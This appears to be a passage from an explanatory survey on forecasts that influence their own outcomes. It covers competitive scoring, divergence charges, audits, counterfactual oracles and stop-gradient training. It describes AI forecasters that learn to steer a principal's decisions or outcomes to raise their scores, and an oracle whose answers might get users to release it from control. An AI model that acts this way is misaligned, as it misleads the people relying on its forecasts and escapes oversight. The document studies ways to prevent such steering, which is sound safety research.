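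The theorem holds for any consistent ranking of forecasts, including a risk-averse one. Competing forecasters also report the odds of every outcome of the plan the company picks, which show how risky the plan is. The company could not learn these odds by selling shares to an expert.

A principal may find it hard to ignore every forecast except the most favourable one. Hudson proves that with exactly two forecasters, the principal can use the average of their forecasts instead, provided she maximises expected utility or has similarly well-behaved preferences. With three, averaging can fail. Suppose two projects have chances of 60% and 55%, and all three forecasters report 0% for the better project and 55% for the other. If one forecaster switches to 100% for the better project and 0% for the other, the averages become 33% and 37%, so the principal still pursues the worse project. Two forecasters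 switching together could change the decision and profit from it. The principal can also pick one forecaster at random and follow that forecaster's advice, which works for any number of forecasters.

Hudson also proves that this is the only kind of *symmetric* rule that works for every consistent ranking. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal doesn't have to build her preferences into the payment. Any symmetric rule that works must pay each forecaster her proper score minus the others' average, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson concludes that this incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident in an AI system, so developers who want it will have to build it in.

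The extra amount can serve as a fee for taking part. Forecasters who expect a payment of zero would lose money if they had to pay for their own research, so the principal may need to pay them this fee. Competition doesn't weaken the reward for research. A study that would raise Dana's Brier score by 0.16 would also raise her payment by 0.16, because she doesn't control Eli's score.

### Forecasts for actions the principal doesn't take

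The theorem guarantees strict honesty only about the action the principal takes. In the example, Dana and Eli could both give the 25% project a 0% chance, and neither could profit by correcting the other. To expose Dana's 0%, Eli would have to get the company to pursue that project by claiming that its chance was above 50%, which is further from the truth than her forecast.

The scoring rule affects how large such a lie can be. Under the logarithmic rule, Eli would claim 51%, because Dana's penalty would be infinite if the project succeeded. She can't safely claim less than about 8%. The limits are also tighter for a project almost as good as the best one. If its true chance were 45%, Eli could get the company to pursue it by exaggerating just over 5 points, so under the Brier score Dana couldn't safely be off by more than that.

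Hudson describes a decision rule that makes honesty strictly best for every action. The principal takes an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best one. If they all told the same lie about an action, any of them could tell the truth instead and win when the principal took that action. But the rule is impractical, since even a tiny disagreement could lead the company to take on a terrible project.

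Choosing at random is safer with competing forecasters than with one. Chen and colleagues' lottery for a single forecaster must give every action some chance, however bad the action is, and the principal has to divide the score by the probability of the action chosen. Hudson's principal can limit the lottery to actions she would accept if she knew the truth. She doesn't need to divide the score, because the forecasters gain nothing by steering her choice. In equilibrium, they report honestly on every action that has a positive chance of being chosen, and each action has the same chance as it would if the principal knew the true probabilities.

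This requires the lottery to meet some conditions. Making the forecast for an action more favourable must never rule that action out, and making it less favourable must never rule out a different action. If an action stays ruled out when its forecast changes, the other actions' chances must stay the same.

But without the division, the incentive can be weak. If the company pursues the 25% project only 5% of the time, reporting 10% for it worsens Dana's score by about 0.001 on average.

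### Searching through many actions

Conditional forecasts remove the forecaster's influence only if the actions are specific enough. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what she would order. A forecaster could predict a poor meal, which might lead her to order something cheap and so help the prediction come true. Asking about every dish at every restaurant would reduce this influence, but she might then have thousands of forecasts to read.

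She can instead split the options into two halves and ask the forecasters what would happen if her final choice came from each half. She keeps the better half and repeats. With 1,024 dishes, she finds the best one after ten comparisons. Hudson proves that the forecasters still have an incentive to be honest, even though early forecasts affect which questions she asks later. The forecasters can reason backwards from the last comparison, so they know which dish she would end up with from either half.

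A shortcut needs only one comparison. The diner asks a separate forecaster, whose pay doesn't depend on the competition, to predict which dish she will choose. She then asks the competing forecasters to compare that dish with all the others as a group. Both methods shift work from the diner to the forecasters, who have to figure out what she would choose from a long menu.

### A test with neural networks

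Hudson tested competition on simulated forecasts of eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities, which depended on the action and on eight numbers describing the situation. A simulated principal with random preferences then picked an action at random, giving higher probability to actions with higher expected utility according to the forecasts.

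The forecasting model was a neural network trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score. Hudson let these adjustments account for how the forecasts changed the principal's choice, so training directly rewarded the model for steering that choice.

Hudson compared a model trained for its own logarithmic score with two competitive versions. In the "exact" version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that always made the same forecast. The other version used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model and train each against the other.

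The model without competition became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered her towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The principal's utility stopped rising at about that point, but it kept rising under both competitive versions. The competitive versions' forecasts also became more accurate across all the actions, and the differences were statistically significant.

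The model's steering was self-reinforcing. The less accurate its forecast for an action, the more it gained by steering the principal away from that action. It also had less incentive to improve the forecast if that would make her more likely to take the action.

The exact version's success follows almost directly from the algebra. The model and its copy always get the same score, so changing the principal's choice can't raise one score above the other, and training only improves the forecasts. The dropout version is a more informative test because its two forecasts can differ.

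In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as training that ignored the model's influence on the principal. The dropout version removed the steering faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and higher utility for the principal, though only its advantage over the training that ignored influence was statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small differences between the copies help because the copy with the more accurate forecast gains if the principal takes the action in question.

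The results changed little when Hudson switched to the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or used more than two forecasters. But in the main experiment every action had some chance of being chosen, so it didn't test a principal who always takes the best action. In one variation the principal chose only among actions with above-median expected utility, which is closer to that case.

The simulation is also weak evidence about the AI systems that worry Hudson most. Developers don't normally train a model through its effect on people's decisions, but Hudson fears that a capable system might search for the report with the best expected score, or that competition between companies might favour systems that steer those decisions. A simulation of a small network with eight actions to forecast doesn't show how competition would affect a system that plans.

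### Forecasters who know different things

Hudson's theorem depends heavily on the forecasters' shared knowledge. Suppose Eli mistakenly thinks the 25% project has a 60% chance and honestly says so. The company believes the more favourable forecast for each project, so if Dana is honest too, it pursues the worse project and she expects to win 0.12 from Eli. She could get the company to pursue the better project only by claiming that it has more than a 60% chance, and she would then expect to lose about 0.01 to Eli.

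Averaging the forecasts would correct Eli's mistake if Dana were honest, because the worse project's average would be 42.5%, below the better project's 50%. But Dana can steer the company towards the worse project, which Eli understands less well, by reporting that the better project has no chance. The better project's average then falls to 25%, and she wins the same 0.12.

Private information causes another difficulty. A forecaster's payment depends on her forecast only if the company takes the action, and its decision may reveal what the other forecasters know. Dana would then want to report the project's chance given that the company chose it, which can differ from her own estimate.

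In a project report on Manifund, a website where donors fund research, Hudson writes that the only hoped-for result the project did not achieve was one dealing with private information. After working on the problem extensively, Hudson thinks it probably can't be solved without unrealistic assumptions. Hudson also reports that differences in information had no effect in the toy experiment.

With AI forecasters, the principal can avoid this problem by using two copies of one model. The copies have the same information, but their honesty depends on how they reason about each other. A causal decision theorist would treat the other copy's report as fixed and do best by telling the truth. An evidential decision theorist would expect the other copy to report whatever she reports. Every report would then score zero, so she would have no reason to be honest or dishonest.

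Human forecasters who agree to share their payments are in the same position. Their payments always sum to zero, so they can't gain or lose money as a pair by lying together. If both wanted the company to approve a project, even a small private benefit from approval would be enough reason to lie. Without a way to enforce the agreement, though, either could break it. For example, if both exaggerated the project's chances, Eli could switch to the truth and win money from Dana while the company still approved the project.

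Competition also doesn't stop a forecaster who can act on the event from manipulating it. If Eli reports 50% and Dana can secretly make success certain, she can do so, report 100%, and gain 0.25.

### Dividing the work instead

A principal with two forecasters could use a simpler scheme. She sells Dana a share in the result and asks her to recommend an action. The principal then asks Eli what that action will lead to and pays him an ordinary proper score. Dana's share makes her want the company to take the best action, and Eli can't influence which one it takes, so both do best by being honest. This works even if they know different things, which is a serious advantage over competition.

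The drawback is that the principal must put a value on the outcome before she can pay Dana. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that the outcome might change the principal's values or her ability to report them. An AI system in Dana's place could profit from deceiving the person who values the outcome. Dividing the work also assumes that the principal maximises expected utility, while competition allows her to be averse to risk in other ways.

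Competition requires the decision maker to compare whole forecasts before she acts. When a decision has thousands of possible outcomes, this could be harder than valuing the one that occurs.

### Prices when every trader is small

Competition can also improve a public forecast of a single event. Oesterheld and colleagues model a simple prediction market in which all traders simultaneously submit one forecast each. The market price is the average of these forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the money. The public reacts to the price, and each trader receives a strictly proper score for her own forecast.

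A trader with 1% of the money has only 1% of the influence she would have if she set the price alone. The limit on her error shrinks in proportion, while her reward for accuracy stays the same. Under the Brier score, her error is at most her share of the money times the influence slope times her report's distance from 50%. If every trader is small enough, all their forecasts are close to the true probability, and so is the price, which is therefore nearly a fixed point.

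The charity appeal whose chance of success is 0.35 + 0.5p shows how quickly this happens. Its fixed point is 70%, and the traders are paid by the Brier score.

| Who trades | Market price | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One trader | 100% | 85% |
| Ten equal traders | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| A hundred equal traders | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| One trader with half the money, many small ones with the rest | 78% | 74% |

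In the last row, the large trader reports 82% and the small traders correctly report 74%. The small traders can't correct the price, because they gain nothing by reporting a number lower than they believe. Donors would learn more from the small traders' reports than from the price. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that if everyone followed those reports instead, the model's assumption about what influences the event might no longer hold.

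The model assumes that all traders know how the public will react and that they trade only once. Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove that an equilibrium exists, and they leave repeated trading as an open question. Having only small traders also doesn't determine which fixed point the market reaches. In the bank example, a price near 90% could be as stable as one near 10%, since no trader could do much to change it.

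Paying traders for beating each other would help even with a large trader. Subtracting another trader's score affects the game when a trader can move the event, although Oesterheld and colleagues say it wouldn't. Suppose everyone in the last row starts at 70%, and the large trader raises her report to 82%. The appeal's chance rises to 73%, and her expected Brier score improves from −0.210 to −0.205. The others' scores improve more, to −0.198, because their 70% is closer to 73% than her 82% is. If the market paid her the difference between her score and another trader's, she would lose 0.007 by raising her report, so she would do better to stay at the fixed point.

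Hudson reports on Manifund that decision markets can also be set up to avoid steering, a result that didn't fit in the paper. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions through such markets as a hard problem in general, and cites the manipulation that Othman and Sandholm found. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover traders who know different things, which is the usual reason to set up a market.

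## Paying for accuracy without paying for predictability

The charity's forecaster gains by exaggerating only because the Brier score rewards her for making the appeal's outcome more predictable. Reporting 76.7% instead of an honest 70% adds 0.0028 to her expected penalty through the squared error, (p − f(p))², but subtracts 0.0055 through the variance of the outcome, f(p)(1 − f(p)). If the principal penalized her only for the squared error, her expected penalty would be zero for an honest report and positive for any other.

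Boeken and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that this works for any strictly proper rule. The principal charges the forecaster the divergence,

G(f(p)) − S(p, f(p))

The forecaster's expected penalty is the best expected score available for an event with probability f(p), minus the expected score of her actual report p, where f(p) is the event's probability once she reports p. Under a strictly proper rule, the penalty is zero when p = f(p) and positive otherwise, so if any accurate forecast exists, only accurate forecasts minimize it. The proof works for any f, including one that jumps or has several fixed points. It also covers events with three or more outcomes, where no proper scoring rule by itself rules out inaccurate forecasts.

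If no accurate forecast exists, the theorem doesn't apply. In the social-distancing example, an outbreak is either certain or impossible after every report, so there is no variance to remove and the charge equals the Brier penalty. The forecaster still does best by reporting 50%.

### Estimating the error from repeated outcomes

The principal doesn't know f(p), and if she did she wouldn't need a forecaster. But she can estimate it if the newspaper publishes the same forecast for several similar appeals. Suppose a share m of n such appeals succeed, and the penalty is (m − p)². Luck makes m differ from f(p), which adds f(p)(1 − f(p))/n to the average penalty. This is the variance of a single outcome divided by n. With one appeal, the penalty is the ordinary Brier penalty and the forecaster reports 76.7%. With two appeals she reports 73.2%, and with ten she reports 70.6%.

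Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of the part due to luck:

charge = (m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

On average, m(1 − m) is (n − 1)/n times the variance, so the correction equals, on average, the amount that luck added. The charge is therefore an unbiased estimate of the squared error. A forecaster who cares only about her expected payment has the same incentives as she would if the principal knew the true chance.

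If she reports 70% for ten appeals, the charge depends on how many succeed:

| Successes out of ten | Squared gap | Correction | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.023 | −0.023 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.018 | −0.008 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.090 |

A negative charge is a payment to the forecaster. An honest forecaster has to break even on average, so her gains from good luck must offset her losses from bad luck.

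With two appeals, the charge is the product of two differences, each equal to the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) minus her report. If she reports 70%, two successes cost her 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, two failures cost her 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and one of each earns her 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. When the true chance is 70%, these results happen 49%, 9% and 42% of the time, so the average charge is zero. With more appeals, the charge is the average of this product over all pairs.

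A single election doesn't provide a pair. Any payment based on its one outcome is an ordinary scoring rule, and no strictly proper scoring rule is immune to steering. Counting the same election ten times doesn't help, because the two differences in each pair would be identical and their product would be the Brier penalty again.

The estimate is also noisy. With ten appeals, an honest forecaster's charge is typically about 0.03 away from zero, while exaggerating to 76.7% costs her only 0.0028 on average. Boeken and colleagues point out that this noise doesn't affect the incentive, however small the sample. The noise would still bother a risk-averse forecaster, and a principal who wanted to detect this exaggeration from the charge would need well over a hundred appeals.

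For quantities such as case numbers, where the forecaster reports a whole distribution, Boeken and colleagues give a similar formula based on distances. The charge is the average distance between the outcomes and random draws from that distribution, minus half the average distance between two outcomes and minus half the average distance between two draws. If the forecast is accurate, all three distances are equal on average, so the charge averages zero.

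Under the logarithmic rule, no charge based on a fixed number of yes-or-no outcomes can have an average equal to the logarithmic divergence, because the average of any such charge is a polynomial in the true chance and the divergence isn't.

### Which outcomes the principal can combine

In Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, the estimate uses outcomes that are independent and have the same probabilities, and both conditions matter.

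If the appeals depend on the same donors, they will tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two appeals, a tenth of the variance comes back into the average charge, and adding more appeals doesn't remove it. Even with a thousand appeals, the forecaster would again report 70.6%. Bank runs would be a harder case, since one run can set off others.

If the events have different chances, the principal can end up paying for mistakes. Suppose she combines two elections in which the forecaster gives each candidate a 70% chance, but the candidates' chances after publication are 90% and 50%. The average charge is 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04, so the forecaster earns an average of 0.04 for being wrong about both. More generally, the forecaster can report the events' average probability for every event and pay nothing, even when the likely events are easy to tell from the unlikely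 ones. The Brier score would have rewarded the forecaster for telling them apart.

The charge does reward research into a probability that all the outcomes share. A study that moves the forecaster from 50% to either 90% or 10% is still worth 0.16 to her, as it was under the Brier score, because without the study she would be off by 40 percentage points either way.

To make the forecaster distinguish between kinds of event, the principal has to estimate the error separately for each kind. In an appendix, Boeken and colleagues extend the divergence to forecasts that depend on background information, comparing each forecast with the event's probability given that information. With the formula above, the principal would need at least two outcomes of each kind, and sorting the events more finely would leave fewer pairs.

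### Charging for conditional forecasts

For a conditional forecast, the principal applies the formula separately to each action and weights each result by how often she saw that action. This works even when other people choose the action, because she doesn't need to know each action's probability, as she would if she divided scores by it.

Boeken and colleagues use an example of two projects, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. Suppose the company pursues the weaker project only if the forecaster gives the better one at most 40% and the weaker one at least 40%. Under the Brier score, her expected score is −0.21 if she reports 40% for both and −0.25 if she reports the truth, so she does better by lying. If the company instead penalizes her by the squared difference between her forecast for the chosen project and its true probability, lying brings a penalty of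 0.0225 and reporting the truth brings none.

They tested the estimate on simulated data from a company that follows this rule two thirds of the time and otherwise picks a project at random. Using between 2 and 46 outcomes, they compared the correct forecast with one that was 20 points too high for both projects, which should receive a penalty of 0.04. The corrected estimate was unbiased, while the uncorrected one had a bias that disappeared as the sample grew. With only two outcomes from the 50% project, the uncorrected estimate would give an honest forecaster an average penalty of 0.125, about three times what the bad forecast should receive.

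The simulation confirms the algebra, but it doesn't test the incentive, since both forecasts were fixed in advance and no forecaster tried to reduce her charge. (The paper also gives the number of simulated datasets as 10,000 in one sentence and 400 in the next.)

The formula needs at least two outcomes for each action, because with only one it divides by zero. A company that took some action only once could leave out that outcome. The forecaster would still lose nothing on average by being honest, but would have less reason to be careful about rare actions.

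### Every accurate forecast costs the same

Suppose a newspaper publishes one forecast for many banks. Each bank responds like the one in the earlier example, and runs on other banks don't affect it. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so none is penalized. The forecaster no longer gains by choosing a more predictable fixed point, but she also has no reason to avoid the one where nine banks in ten suffer a run.

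The principal can break this tie cheaply if she knows which outcome she prefers. If she charges the forecaster the squared error for each bank and adds a bonus of 0.01 for each bank that avoids a run, the forecaster does best by reporting about 9.5%, which leaves a 9.8% chance of a run. The bonus doesn't have to outweigh a difference in predictability, as it would under the Brier score, so even a tiny one breaks the tie, and it distorts the forecast only slightly. But a forecaster with an equally small private incentive to cause runs would report a little over 90%.

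The charge gives especially weak protection against private interests when the forecaster's influence is strong. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.97, the charge for reporting 0% would be only about 0.0006, even though that report would make the event almost 78 percentage points less likely.

A correct forecast can also lead to a harmful action, as Boeken and colleagues acknowledge. The retrained radiotherapy model, for example, would have incurred no charge. A conditional forecast doesn't solve this by itself. The forecaster who understated the better project's prospects to steer the company towards the weaker one no longer profits from lying, but the lie still earns her exactly as much as the truth. For the lie to earn her less, the company would sometimes have to try the better project.

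### A flat fee with an audit

Chan removes the reward for predictability more directly, by paying the forecaster the same fee whatever happens and fining her if an audit finds that she misreported. The paper's example of an audit is a subpoena for the documents of a financial institution suspected of misreporting an economic figure.

The forecaster's expected payment is the fee minus the expected fine. The expected fine is zero only if she reports q, the probability before anyone publishes a forecast, so any fine above zero makes q her best report. Her payment doesn't depend on the outcome, so she gains nothing by influencing it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Chan studies only particular influence functions, but that limitation doesn't matter for the flat fee, because the influence function doesn't affect her payment.

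Adding the same audit to a proper score only reduces the misreport, because the score still rewards steering. When people drift towards the forecast and the principal uses the Brier score, Chan derives the best report exactly. If the expected fine is k times the squared gap, and k is large enough for a single best report to exist, she misses q by

α(2q − 1) / (2k + 2 − 4α)

unless this would take her below 0 or above 100%. Here α is the strength of her influence. In the charity example, raising k from 1 to 10 brings her report down from 72.5% to 70.4%, and a k of 40 brings it to 70.1%. With the flat fee, even a k of 0.01 would make her report exactly 70%.

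An obvious objection is that the auditor needs to know the honest answer. Chan concedes that the model assumes the auditor has this knowledge, and that an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as the truth.

How much the auditor needs to know depends on how she sets the fine. Suppose the auditor makes her own estimate of q and fines the forecaster in proportion to the squared gap between that estimate and the forecaster's report. The forecaster then does best by reporting the average estimate she expects from the auditor. If she thinks the auditor is right on average, she reports honestly, even if individual estimates are often far off. But if she believes q is 70% and expects the auditor to estimate 60%, she reports 60%. The principal then learns the auditor's opinion, and the forecaster has a reason to hide whatever she alone knows.

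An auditor avoids this problem by looking for evidence of what the forecaster believed, such as internal emails. But such an audit can expose lying but not ignorance, so a forecaster paid a flat fee has no reason to do research. Chan says that a good payment scheme should also encourage experts to learn, and that it is unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm that fails an audit.

Boeken and colleagues' charge can be seen as an audit that uses the observed frequency of outcomes as the auditor's estimate. That frequency is right on average, and the correction removes the effect of luck. A developer could also use the charge as a training penalty for an algorithm, since it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes.

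However, Chan's auditor checks the chance as it stood before publication, which outcomes can't reveal once the forecast is published. The auditor would accept a forecast of 80% for the candidate whose chance of winning falls from 80% to 69% once a newspaper publishes it. If the principal could observe many such elections, Boeken and colleagues' charge for that forecast would average about 0.012. To check the 80% against outcomes, she would need elections in which nobody had published the forecast.

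## Separating the forecast's influence from its score

A principal can estimate a forecaster's error from outcomes only if she publishes the same forecast for several similar events, but often she has just one election or one bank. She can still keep the forecaster from gaining by influencing the outcome if she scores only forecasts that nobody has acted on. If the forecaster is a machine-learning model, its developer can also train it to match the outcomes of its forecasts without rewarding it for changing them.

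### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

In AI safety research, an *oracle* is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make a pessimistic assumption about such a system. At least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it from their control, and it would get the highest possible reward if they did. Their *counterfactual oracle* gains nothing by giving that answer. It works in four steps:

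1. The principal asks about something that an automated system can check later, and the oracle records its forecast.
2. A random device hides the forecast with a small probability, such as 1%.
3. If the device hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. The automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a strictly proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.

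Write e for the chance that the device hides the forecast, and q₀ for the event's probability when it does. A report of p has an expected reward of

e · S(p, q₀) + (1 − e) · 0

Since nobody reads a hidden forecast, q₀ doesn't depend on p, and the oracle does best by reporting q₀. The influence function f is no longer in the formula, so the argument works for a single event with any number of outcomes, however people react to published forecasts. In the charity example, the oracle gains nothing by raising its report from 70% to 76.7%, because its score counts only when donors haven't seen the number.

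Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the design fails if the oracle can manipulate the automated system. It also fails if the forecaster wants something besides her score. A division head who would benefit from a project's approval would still exaggerate, because the officer reads 99% of her forecasts.

Rare scoring also weakens the incentive to be careful. Under the Brier score, a 10-point misreport lowers the expected score by 0.01 if the system scores every forecast, but by only 0.0001 if it scores one in a hundred. The principal could multiply the scores by 100, but that would make the payments as uneven as those in the lottery over actions.

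The principal also has to give up the hidden answers completely. If she asks a second oracle the same question after losing the first answer, the first oracle may anticipate this and predict what happens once people have read the second answer. That second answer might be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Some questions have no outcome to score unless somebody acts. If the principal asks whether a medical treatment will work, doctors have to try the treatment even when the device hides the forecast.

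*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the principal sees every answer. The system uses a model of the world in which its answers sometimes disappear, and computes the best answer for the case where they do. The principal loses no answers, but she also has no unread forecasts to check, so she has to trust the system's model of a situation that never occurs.

### The price of describing an unread forecast

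The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated the consequences with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw a forecast. If a forecast was published, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits, using only cases in which the forecast was hidden.

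The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the network learns to predict 6. Publishing that number raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for giving it.

This matters less when the principal wants a warning, as in the social-distancing example. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating.

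A forecast's influence matters more to someone who has to live with the outcome after everyone has read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption behind a counterfactual answer becomes false as soon as the user reads the answer, and that the user knew this would happen when she asked. A campaign manager who reads that her candidate has an 80% chance of winning needs to know that publication has lowered it to 69%. The objection is convincing for her, but not for an official who wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes.

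Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, whose published answers do count towards its reward. It must choose from a short list of answers that the principal considers safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. The list limits the damage the oracle can do, but the oracle can still influence the outcome, because naming a company can lead investors to buy its shares. They therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it.

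### Sealed forecasts and short horizons

A principal who only wants to find out who forecasts well can seal every forecast until the event is over. The influence function is then constant, so the classical guarantee holds. Nobody can use the forecasts to make decisions while they are sealed, but she can score all of them, whereas the counterfactual oracle's principal scores only the few that the device hides.

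The principal might use sealed forecasts to select a forecaster and then publish that person's later forecasts. This would test the forecaster's skill without rewarding influence, but it wouldn't keep the forecaster honest once the published forecasts counted towards their pay. If the principal instead seals a random tenth of the forecasts and scores only those, the arrangement is a counterfactual oracle. The forecaster must not know in advance which forecasts the principal will seal, because a forecaster who knew could be careful only with those.

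Forecasters can also reduce their influence by predicting events that are too close for anyone to change. Bracher and colleagues (2021), quoted by Boeken and colleagues, did this for Covid-19. If new distancing rules take two weeks to reduce recorded cases, a forecast can change its own outcome through those rules only if it is for a date more than two weeks away.

A one-week forecast comes too late for officials who need two weeks to affect cases. Short horizons also help only when people react slowly. When FiveThirtyEight published a mistaken forecast on election night in 2018, government bond yields moved that same evening.

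### Correcting a forecast until it holds

Suppose a newspaper has published a 50% forecast for the charity appeal. It then privately asks a second forecaster for the appeal's chance of success, and she honestly reports 66%. If the newspaper publishes 66% for the next, similar appeal and asks her privately again, she reports 69.2%. The next round gives 69.8%. Each correction removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the fixed point of 70%.

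Developers do something similar when they retrain a model on new data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes how a model's predictions change the data that later versions of the model encounter. Perdomo and colleagues studied this process in *Performative Prediction*. Repeated retraining can settle only at a performatively stable forecast p*, which maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all reports p. This maximisation varies p but holds f(p*) constant, so under a strictly proper rule the stable forecasts are the fixed points of f, as Oesterheld and colleagues note.

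Replacing each forecast with the probability that results from publishing it can fail when people react strongly against the forecast. In the example with officials whose threshold lies somewhere from 40% to 60%, publishing 51% gives a 45% chance of an outbreak. Publishing 45% gives a 75% chance, publishing 75% makes an outbreak impossible, and publishing 0% makes it certain. The forecasts then alternate between 0% and 100%, and each is completely wrong. If the newspaper instead moves only a tenth of the way toward the resulting probability each time, its forecast goes from 51% to 50.4% and then settles at 50%.

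Gradient descent takes such partial steps. After each outcome, it adjusts the model in the direction that would have improved the score for that outcome. Under the Brier score, this moves the forecast slightly towards 1 after a success and towards 0 after a failure.

Suppose each training step moves the forecast 1% of the distance to the outcome, and the model reports 76.7%, the best-scoring report for the charity appeal. Appeals with that forecast succeed only 71.3% of the time, so the average step lowers the forecast by about 0.05 points. Training therefore moves the model away from that report and towards 70%. This procedure follows the accuracy term in the formula for V′, G″(p)(f(p) − p), and leaves out the steering term. Oesterheld and colleagues call the result a *stop-gradient* objective, because the calculation stops before it reaches the forecast's effect on the outcome.

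They prove that such training converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough to that point and the forecast's influence there is weak enough. Their simplest version uses the exact probability f(p). When training uses single random outcomes instead, the average step is the same, but the steps must shrink over time for the forecast to settle.

The result depends on the training method. If a developer has the model try different reports and reinforces those with high scores, the scores include the effect of steering. The same happens if the model learns to predict the score of each possible report and then chooses the report with the highest predicted score. Both methods lead towards 76.7%.

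The number of trials needed to find the better report depends on how much influence the model has. With the charity's slope of 0.2, exaggerating improves the expected score by only 0.0027. The developer would need about 50,000 trials of each report for that difference to reach two standard errors. With a slope of 0.5, claiming certainty improves the score by 0.06, and fewer than 200 trials of each would be enough.

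### Where the starting point decides

Retraining doesn't reward the model for reaching one fixed point rather than another, but it still ends at one of them. In the bank example, a newspaper that first publishes 59% and keeps replacing its forecast with the resulting probability reaches 52% after ten updates, 13% after twenty and 10% after thirty. If it starts at 61%, it reaches 67%, 86% and 90% after the same numbers of updates. A difference of two percentage points in the first forecast therefore determines whether one bank in ten suffers a run or nine in ten do, although nobody aimed at either result.

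Oesterheld and colleagues consider this training method safer than maximising the score, because the model doesn't choose the fixed point to serve a goal. That is an advantage if the model is highly capable and the most predictable outcome is disastrous. The method doesn't protect against reaching a disastrous outcome by accident. Someone who controls the first forecast can also choose the result, so the developer has to consider that forecast even though the training method ignores it.

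### Learning without regret

Many learning algorithms aim to keep *regret* low. Regret is how much better an algorithm would have scored by following the best available adviser. When forecasts influence events, the definition must specify which outcomes to use when scoring the adviser.

Oesterheld and colleagues judge the adviser on the outcomes that followed the algorithm's own forecasts. The adviser knows what the algorithm reported, and so knows f(p), but can't foresee the random outcome. The best advice is to report f(p), so the expected regret in each round is

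S(f(p), f(p)) − S(p, f(p))

This is the divergence, the same quantity that Boeken and colleagues propose to charge the forecaster. Another definition, which Jagadeesan and colleagues used in 2022, gives the adviser the outcomes that her own forecasts would have caused. For the charity appeal, the two definitions favour different reports:

| Report for every appeal | Regret per appeal, outcomes as they were | Regret per appeal, outcomes the adviser would have caused |
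|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.0027 |
| 76.7% | 0.0028 | 0 |

Theorem 10 of Oesterheld and colleagues covers the first definition. Under a strictly proper rule, an algorithm's average regret shrinks to zero if and only if the average gap between its forecasts and the resulting probabilities does too. The theorem assumes that the influence function is continuous over the reports the algorithm uses and that the algorithm's scores don't vary too much.

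The forecasts don't have to converge. An algorithm could report a 10% chance of a bank run on some days and 90% on others and still have no regret, since each forecast is accurate when reported. If its forecasts do converge, the limit is a fixed point.

The result would not hold under a stricter comparison in which the adviser could foresee every outcome and reported it with certainty. Her Brier score would always be 0, so the algorithm could reduce its regret only by improving its own score, and it would again do best by steering the outcome.

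### How the incentive could return

A developer builds a stop-gradient objective into training. A human forecaster who is paid for her score would lose money by applying it to herself. Hudson describes four ways an AI forecaster trained with this objective could still come to exploit its influence.

If the system considers several reports, predicts the score of each and gives the one with the best predicted score, it will find 76.7% without any training on published forecasts. A developer might build in such a search, or the system might learn to search because it helps with other tasks.

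Selection among systems could have the same effect. A developer who keeps the models with the best records, or customers who buy from the company with the best record, will favour models that exaggerate in the direction that improves their scores.

The incentive could also appear when a developer trains a model on past events and then publishes its forecasts. Forecasts can't change past events, so a model that tries to be accurate and one that tries to get a high score behave identically in training. They may behave differently once people read their forecasts, and the training scores don't show which kind of model the developer has. Hudson's last possibility is that developers will build powerful systems without gradient-based training, and the argument about stop-gradients would not apply to those systems.

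*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides some experimental evidence on selection. It tested simple learners on a problem in which influencing outcomes would improve their scores. In each round, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the accurate prediction was zero for each. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other would have no randomness in the next round and would be easy to predict.

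Such a prediction immediately adds at least 0.25 to the learner's expected squared error but reduces its error in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it adjusts each prediction to the number that has just appeared, so the later benefit never counts in favour of the earlier prediction.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. Learners that had made the other number predictable had lower errors at selection, so the method could lead to high rates of failure even though the measure of accuracy had not changed. In a simulated system for recommending content, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

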